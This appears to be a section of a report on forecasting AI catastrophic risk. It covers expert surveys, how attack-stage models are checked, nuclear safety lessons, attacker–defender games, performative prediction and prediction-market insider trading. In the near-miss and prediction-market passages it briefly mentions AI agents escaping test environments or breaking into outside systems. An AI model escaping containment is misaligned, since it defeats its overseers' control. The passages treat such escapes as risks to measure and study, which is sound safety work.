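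One of those capabilities was matching a team of virologists on a written test. Experts had typically expected this around 2030, but AI models had already done it. Anyone who quoted 0.3% as the experts' view of the present was therefore using a forecast for conditions that no longer held. A constant annual risk of 0.3% gives about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years, while 1.5% gives 14%.

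Some experts may have had good reason not to move to 1.5%. They may have expected the test to be hard and assumed that any AI model able to pass it would also be very useful in a laboratory. An early pass might then mean that the test was easier than they thought. The later laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage, supports this explanation. Experience will not settle the question soon, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely at either level of risk.

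The estimate for safeguards may be more useful to a government than either figure. It suggests that experts thought known measures could remove most of the added risk, although this judgement is also untested.

### Two expert surveys, two kinds of catastrophe

Surveys that cover many AI risks produce much higher figures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no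 new measures.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel different questions in Wave 9, the mid-2026 survey that also covered government restrictions on AI releases.

| Survey | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean of 21%, or 12% with "pragmatic" measures |
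| LEAP Wave 9 | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | By end of 2050 | Medians of 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters), 35% (public) |
| LEAP Wave 9 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | Expert medians of 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| LEAP Wave 9 | The same | By 2050 | 1% if slow, 5% if rapid |
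| LEAP Wave 9 | The same | By 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |

Comparing the surveys requires adjusting for their different periods. LEAP's experts also gave a 25% chance that the 50-death event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives 62% × 25%, or about 16%. The LEAP estimate covers every kind of AI-driven event and uses a death threshold 20,000 times lower than the Delphi study's, so it should be higher than the Delphi estimate. But it is lower than the 21% that the Delphi panel gave for weapons and cyberattacks alone.

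Wording probably explains part of this. The Delphi study's question also counted severe damage to democracy or privacy. It covered harm over five years, so an expert could have added up the losses from many incidents, while LEAP's question covered a single event. Losses of $100 billion over five years average $20 billion a year, and the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. Only part of that involved AI, but an expert adding up losses could reasonably have thought they might reach $100 billion. People who divide points among five boxes also tend to put some in each, which can inflate the probability of extreme outcomes.

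The two surveys also summarized their answers differently. The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues reported means, while LEAP reported medians, so a worried minority would have raised only the Delphi figures. For example, if eight experts say 2% and two say 90%, the mean is almost 20% but the median is 2%.

Panel selection may have contributed too. Participants in the Delphi study rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Some participants volunteered through a public form. The team also invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to answer such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

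The LEAP results suggest that estimates depend more on how the event is defined than on which panel is asked. The experts' answers imply a 16% chance of the 50-death event by 2031, but the same experts gave at most a 1% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030. Superforecasters usually give lower estimates of extreme risks than experts do, but they gave a higher one for the 50-death event. Some real disagreement between the panels may remain, but measuring it would require asking both the same question.

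Combining the Delphi study's risks as if they were independent would also be a mistake. An AI-designed weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and one disaster could cause several others. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance, assuming independence would give an 85% chance of at least one. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined risk and warn against inferring it from the separate figures.

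### Estimates that nobody can check

The central objection to these numbers is that nobody can validate an estimate for an attack that has never happened. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that validating an AI risk model requires the very outcomes it is meant to help people prevent. A detailed model may even be worse than an acknowledged guess, because its formulas make judgements look like measurements. A company could also adjust a few inputs until the risk of releasing its new AI model looked acceptable.

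One option is to test each stage of an attack separately. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 10% chance of success, so that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. Testing the whole attack would take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce a few successes. With 100 trials of each stage, 500 in all, researchers could typically estimate the attack's overall chance of success to within a factor of two. They would have to start each trial from the position a real attacker would be in after the previous stage, and include active defenders. These tests still cannot measure how many people want to carry out the attack.

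Analysts can also use the models to compare interventions instead of estimating total harm. In a model that multiplies its inputs, a measure that halves the success rate of one stage halves the expected harm, whatever the other inputs are. Two analysts who estimate annual losses at $1 billion and $10 billion would therefore agree on the measure's relative effect. They might still disagree about whether to pay for it, because at a cost of $1 billion a year it would save $0.5 billion on the first estimate and $5 billion on the second.

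Omitted routes weaken this defence too. If an attack has a 3.1% chance through the known stages and a 2% chance through a route nobody listed, halving the chance of success at one known stage cuts the total from 5.1% to 3.5%, a reduction of about 30% rather than the 50% the model predicts. Comparisons are most trustworthy when several models with different structures rank the measures in the same order.

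A third reply is to publish the uncertainty and each expert's reasons. Critics can then find the input they dispute, which they can't do when an official says only that a risk is "significant". Jackson and colleagues also recommend varying each input to see how much the result changes. If doubling a number barely affects the total, its accuracy matters less. But a model with stable results can still be wrong, and a published range doesn't cover mistakes in the model's structure unless someone has deliberately allowed for them.

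Models of common crimes are easier to check. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and records show no change, that is evidence against the model. LEAP's cybercrime forecasts allow a similar test. Its median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the corresponding forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. If these forecasts prove accurate, they would support the estimates for fraud and ransomware, but lend little support to those for attacks on power grids.

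### What reactors and spacecraft taught

Nuclear engineers faced the same objection in 1975, when the US Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. No commercial reactor had yet had such an accident. The study divided possible accidents into chains of equipment failures and human errors, and estimated the probability of each failure or error from whatever data were available. In 1978 a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979.

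Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers while regulators were concentrating on the rupture of large pipes. Its ranking of dangers was useful even though its overall probability estimate was doubtful. This supports using AI risk models first to compare risks.

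Nuclear engineers also learned to look for shared causes of failure. In March 1975, a worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that disabled several safety systems at once. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Multiplying the generators' individual failure rates, as if they failed independently, would have made that disaster look almost impossible. Similarly, when many companies depend on the same few AI providers, a failure at one provider could affect many of them at once.

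Risk estimates can differ greatly depending on who supplies them. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. By the end of the programme, two of 135 flights had ended with the loss of the shuttle. An AI company's managers have a similar interest in low numbers, which is a good reason to have outsiders elicit the estimates and to publish those of the technical staff separately.

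The most useful nuclear practice for AI may be the study of near misses. Since 1979 the US regulator has taken real incidents in which some safety barriers failed and calculated the chance that the remaining ones would have failed too. AI laboratories could do the same when an agent escapes a test environment. Under a risk model with five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, an agent that completed the first three would have a 25% chance of completing the last two. If eight such incidents occurred and none of the agents completed all five stages, the probability of that result under the model would be 0.75⁸, or 10%, so the modellers would have some reason to think their estimates for the last two stages were too high.

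## When opponents adapt and forecasts change the outcome

Risk models built from attack steps treat the attackers' choices as quantities to estimate. But attackers watch their victims and change their plans, which can make a forecast wrong even if they never see it. A forecast also changes the probability of the event when people read it and act on it. Keeping the forecast secret would remove this second effect, but attackers would still look for the weakest defence.

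### An attacker and a defender

Suppose that once a month a criminal group attacks either a hospital or a school, and a security agency can guard only one of them. An attack on the guarded target fails. A successful attack earns the group $3 million from the hospital or $1 million from the school, and the victim loses the same amount. Neither side sees the other's choice in advance.

If the agency always guards the hospital, the group will attack the school, and if the agency then moves to the school, the group will return to the hospital. The agency does best by choosing at random, with odds that give the group the same expected gain from either target. Let g be the chance that the agency guards the hospital. The group can expect to gain 3(1 − g) from attacking the hospital and g from attacking the school, and these are equal when g = 3/4. The group also does best by choosing at random.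 If it attacks the hospital with probability a, the agency can expect to lose 1 − a by guarding the hospital and 3a by guarding the school, and these are equal when a = 1/4.

A forecaster who knows the two sides' gains and losses can predict that over a hundred months, the group will attack the hospital about 25 times and the school about 75 times. For next month alone, the best possible forecast is a 25% chance of an attack on the hospital, and more data on past attacks cannot improve it. But if the agency always guarded the school because it was the more likely target, the group would switch to the hospital, and the average monthly loss would rise from $0.75 million to $3 million.

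Extrapolating a trend can also mislead. Suppose better AI tools double the damage an attack on the hospital can do, from $3 million to $6 million. The same calculation then gives g = 6/7 and a = 1/7. The agency guards the hospital more often, so attacks on it fall from 25% to 14% of the total.

Many real attackers are less calculating than this. Criminals reuse methods that work, which is one reason defenders can forecast the exploitation of known software flaws fairly well. The game fits a few capable opponents who study their target, such as state hackers. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* applies similar reasoning to AI-enabled biological weapons. If defenders spend heavily on preventing them, an attacker may choose another kind of attack, so the essay recommends also investing in rapid response to unforeseen emergencies.

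### Why intelligence surprises recur

Intelligence analysts face a harder problem than the forecaster in the game, because they don't know what the opponent wants. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) describes intelligence as a contest between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job. He explains that a plan may exist in only a few people's heads and can change quickly. Deception is also fairly easy, and analysts who know this have reason to doubt even accurate reports.

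Jervis studied two American intelligence failures, over the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 and over Iraq's supposed weapons programmes before the 2003 war. He found errors in both, but concluded that better analysis would mainly have made the analysts less certain, without leading them to the right answer. Less certainty would still have improved their forecasts. If analysts had lowered their probability that Iraq had active weapons programmes from 90% to 70%, their Brier score would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.49.

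Past behaviour is a poor guide when an opponent does something new. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, recalls that the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days in 1962. Without photographs, CIA analysts relied on past Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union had never placed offensive missiles in a country like Cuba, so they wrongly concluded that it had not done so there. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, expects AI systems trained on historical data to make the same kind of mistake. He does not test this, and a language model that has read about the Cuban crisis may be able to imagine a similar move. In a longer article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), he accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but does not accept that it will end strategic surprise.

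Brenner also cites the scholar Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. The equivalent in the hospital game would be leaving the hospital unguarded because only a reckless group would attack it.

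Leaders sometimes reject the warnings they receive. Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) attributes major failures more to the psychology of leaders than to analysts who missed the relevant data. His later book *Surprise Attack* (1982) gives the example of Stalin, who had ample warning of Germany's invasion in 1941 but thought he could prevent it by not taking provocative defensive measures. Better forecasts would not have helped much unless Stalin had believed them.

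A forecaster who dismisses every warning will usually be right. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. The official said that colleagues came to him every year with predictions of war, and that he denied them each time and was wrong only twice. On yearly yes-or-no predictions, he would have been right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars.

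### When no published forecast can be correct

Even if the attacker's plans are fixed, a forecaster who understands the situation perfectly may have no correct number to publish, because the government reads the forecast and responds to it. Suppose the risk of a major attack is 20% if the government does nothing and 2% if it acts, and it acts whenever the published forecast is 10% or more. Any forecast of 10% or more is then too high, because the government acts and the risk falls to 2%. Any forecast below 10% is too low, because the government does nothing and the risk stays at 20%.

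The difficulty comes from the sudden jump at 10%. If the risk instead falls smoothly, as 20% minus the forecast, then publishing a forecast of 10% produces a risk of 10%. Mathematicians call a forecast that matches the risk it produces a fixed point.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public economic forecasts were generally impossible because they could defeat themselves. A forecaster who allowed for the public's reaction would find that people reacted to the adjusted forecast too, and so on forever. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered this argument with a theorem. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome that follows from publishing it. A correct public forecast is a value for which

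R(P) = P

At least one such value exists if R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, and stays within fixed limits. For a probability, a graph can show why. The true risk is plotted as a curve against the published forecast, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve cannot be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0% or above it at 100%, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. In the first example, the curve drops from 20% to 2% and jumps over the diagonal without meeting it.

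The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster needs to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

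A real government's threshold is rarely as exact as 10%. Suppose its chance of acting rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 5% to certainty at 15%. The jump at 10% disappears, and a forecast of about 10.4% is correct even after the government reacts to it. But suppose a forecaster who didn't know the curve started at 12% and kept correcting for the government's reaction. The next forecasts would be 7.4% and 15.7%, and after that they would alternate between 2% and 20%.

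### Stable points in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem since 2020 under the name performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on its predictions. Settings θₛ are performatively stable if, for every other choice θ,

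average error of θₛ on D(θₛ) ≤ average error of θ on D(θₛ)

A stable model doesn't change when it is retrained on data from people acting on its forecasts. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average error when each candidate is judged on the data its own use would produce. A stable model isn't always optimal. In the smooth example, the stable forecast is 10%, with an expected Brier score of 0.09. Publishing 20% would reduce the risk to zero and earn a score of 0.04, which is better because lower Brier scores mean less error. The forecaster would therefore score better with a false alarm that prevented the attack than with an accurate forecast that left a 10% risk.

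The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but the proof of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when it does, every strictly proper score can reward a forecast other than the self-consistent one, which matches the event's probability after the forecast has had its effect. For smooth scores, and under reasonable assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. An agency that pays forecasters by their scores could therefore give them a financial reason to exaggerate.

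Repeated retraining finds a stable point under certain conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states them as requirements on the error function and on how strongly the data react to the model:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the model. The constant γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. For a single probability and squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition requires a one-point change in the forecast to shift the risk by less than one point. If the risk is 20% minus half the forecast, repeated correction gives forecasts of 20%, 10%, 15%, 12.5% and so on, settling at 13.3%. If the risk is 20% minus the whole forecast, the forecast alternates between 20% and 0% forever.

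Reaching a stable point does not guarantee good forecasts. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. Retraining can also lead to different stable points depending on where it starts, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026).

Randomizing can keep forecasts calibrated even when the public's reaction jumps. In the first example, a forecaster could publish 9.9% in four cases out of nine and 10% in the other five. Attacks would follow 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, or 10% overall. Rounded to whole percentages, the forecasts would appear perfectly calibrated. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomized forecasts can pass such tests however abruptly outcomes respond. He also shows that they can be useless, because perfectly calibrated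 forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In this example, the forecaster would in effect be choosing at random which threats the government acted on.

These results assume that the same forecast always has the same effect. Perdomo and colleagues state that a model must produce the same data each time it is used. This is doubtful for attackers because they learn. If an AI company retrains its misuse filter each month and attackers keep inventing new ways to disguise their requests, reusing last month's filter this month would produce different data.

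### Safeguards and races

AI companies' safety frameworks contain thresholds much like the government's 10%. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It had not established that the model had reached that threshold. The next month, OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach its "High" level for biology and was preparing safeguards.

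In both cases, the company's own statements document that its expectations led to the safeguards, but the safeguards' effect on the outcome is only asserted. If nobody uses these models to make a weapon, the safeguards may have prevented it, or the models may never have been capable enough. The laboratory trial with novices makes the second explanation plausible for models from mid-2025, but it cannot rule out the first.

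A forecast can also encourage the event it describes. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run because they expect others to withdraw their money are trackers.

Governments could behave like trackers in an AI race. Suppose each of two governments will start a crash programme if it thinks the other probably will. If both believe a published forecast that gives an 80% chance of a race, both will start, but if they believe one that gives a 20% chance, neither will. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, and nobody could tell from the outcome whether the forecaster had predicted it or helped to cause it.

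People have used forecasts to argue both for racing to build advanced AI and for slowing down. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published essays in which he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 strikingly plausible and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Five months later, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The timing does not show that the essays caused the recommendation, and commercial competition was already pushing companies to go faster.

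AI 2027, published in April 2025, described a race that ends in disaster and an alternative ending in which the United States slows down. Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it, which shows that the forecast reached a senior official but not whether it affected policy. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community* warns that advocates may be tempted to use forecasts as propaganda by asking leading questions or choosing forecasters who already agree with them.

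### Bets on secret operations

Prediction markets add a financial reason to influence or exploit a forecast. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 7 cents implies a probability of about 7%.

On 3 January 2026, US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Master Sergeant Gannon Ken Van Dyke helped plan and carry out the operation, according to the indictment described in CryptoPotato's *US Soldier Charged With Using Classified Intel to Win $400K on Polymarket*. Prosecutors allege that he staked about $33,034 on Polymarket, an online prediction market, in about 13 bets on events in Venezuela, and profited by about $409,881. Newsmax's *Soldier's Arrest Puts Scrutiny on Prediction Markets* (2026) calls this the first known US criminal prosecution for insider trading on a prediction market. Inquisitr's *U.S. Soldier Allegedly Made $400,000 in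 Prediction Market Bets Using Classified Information* reports that Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) reports that in August prosecutors asked the judge to reject his motion to dismiss the case.

If he held his contracts until they paid out, these figures imply that he paid an average of at most about 7.5 cents per $1 contract. Market prices therefore reflected a low probability of events he allegedly knew were planned, and his purchases had not raised prices enough to warn anyone.

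In a similar case, Israel charged an army reservist and a civilian in February 2026 over bets that allegedly drew on classified reports, according to Protos' *Israeli soldier allegedly used military secrets to gamble on Polymarket*. By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the US Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*), though a referral doesn't prove wrongdoing.

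Insider trading can make a market more accurate, but a security agency has good reason not to welcome it. If Van Dyke had bet enough to raise the price to 80%, Maduro's guards could have moved Maduro in response, making a correct forecast of his capture wrong. Polymarket says it is increasing its internal monitoring, according to ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026). Effective monitoring would protect secrets, but it would also remove some of the best-informed traders.

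These cases concern military operations, but AI companies have similar secrets. An employee could bet on an unannounced model release or an undisclosed break-out by an agent. A hacker could bet that an attack will happen and then carry it out, so the winnings would help pay for the attack.

Manipulators can also target a prediction market's price or the source used to settle its bets. In November 2025, someone made an unauthorized edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine, which briefly showed a Russian advance in a town whose capture people were betting on through Polymarket. A connection between the edit and the bets is plausible but unproven.

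Raising a prediction market's price for a rare event may be easier than it looks. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community* proposes that donors commit money in advance, for instance $100 million to be released when a trusted forecast of a costly AI-enabled cyberattack reaches 5%. An organization hoping for some of this money could buy contracts to raise the price from 3% to 5%. If 3% was correct, other traders could profit by betting against the new price, but they would have to stake 95 cents to gain an average of 2 cents. That return of about 2% is less than a year's interest at 4%, so they might leave the wrong price alone. The donors could reduce this risk by requiring several independent forecasts to reach 5%.

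Prices may be too low for the worst disasters. A reader commenting on the same essay points out that nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so traders have no financial reason to bet on it.

### How to judge a warning that people acted on

A successful warning can look like a mistake. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's observation that if analysts predict a war and the attacker cancels because surprise is lost, their success makes the prediction false. In May 1973, the Israeli command considered an Arab attack more likely than it did in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility when nothing happened in May, and he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Israel's preparations may have prevented an attack in May, or none may have been planned. Thwarted attacks also attract less attention than successful ones,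 as the US Army War College's War Room notes, so a record based on news reports will undercount warnings that worked.

Conditional forecasts remove the contradiction in the first example. The forecaster can publish "20% if the government does nothing and 2% if it acts", and both numbers can be correct. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends this for AI risks in particular, and suggests that some disagreement about those risks comes from unstated assumptions about how society will respond. The method requires a clear definition of "acts", and each case tests only one of the two numbers. If the government always acts on the warning, fifty such cases should produce about one attack, which tests the 2% but not the 20%. When a government can't help every threatened organization at once, it could choose by lottery whom to help first, then compare the results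 with those for the organizations still waiting.

Another option is to keep some forecasts sealed until the deadline and then score them. This works only if nobody leaks the forecasts and the forecasters don't make the security decisions themselves. The main objection is ethical, because a forecaster who believes a hospital faces a 20% risk should warn it, even if the warning spoils the test. Sealed forecasts are therefore better suited to events that nobody could prevent in time.

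An agency can also warn some sites and compare them with similar sites that it did not warn. Suppose it warns 100 hospitals but not another 100, and each group would otherwise suffer 10 attacks. If attackers respond by moving five attacks to the unwarned group, the agency will count 5 attacks on warned hospitals and 15 on unwarned ones. The warning will seem to have cut attacks by two-thirds, although the total is still 20. The comparison is valid only if attackers don't switch targets, which the agency can check by tracking the total.

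Forecasters can predict leading indicators, events that tend to come before an attack, and score those predictions even when defenders stop the attack. A forecaster who expects a group to attack power companies could also forecast how many of the companies will see the group scanning their networks or sending fraudulent emails. This approach assumes that the indicators keep the same relationship to attacks and that the attacker doesn't fake or hide them. Egypt prepared for its October 1973 attack under cover of a military exercise, so Israeli officers could see the troops moving but misread their purpose.

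### When the effect is too small to matter

Many forecasts have little effect on the outcome. *Predictions about catastrophic risks* concedes that most predictions are not very influential, and a reader argues in a comment below it that cases with no self-consistent forecast are unusual. The few forecasts on the Metaculus question about when an AI would gain access to outside systems almost certainly had no effect on the Hugging Face break-in.

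Even widely read warnings can have slow effects. Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017, but two months later the worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. If the risk without a forecast were 20%, and each percentage point in a forecast lowered it by only 0.05 points, the self-consistent forecast would be 20/1.05, or about 19%. The forecaster could reasonably ignore this one-point difference because it is much smaller than the usual uncertainty in such estimates.

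Reflexivity matters most when a few people read the forecast and can act before the deadline. An AI company can delay a release, and the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 with a single order. Thousands of hospitals can't replace their old computers that quickly, so a forecast for next month usually needs less correction for reflexivity if it depends on hospitals than if it depends on a company's chief executive.

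Attackers can adapt quickly even when defenders are slow to respond. In April 2017, hackers published a stolen attack tool. The WannaCry worm used it four weeks later, when many organizations had still not installed the fix released in March. Because defenders were so slow, a forecaster that April could safely have ignored the effect of publishing a forecast, but would have been badly wrong to assume that attackers would keep using their old tools.
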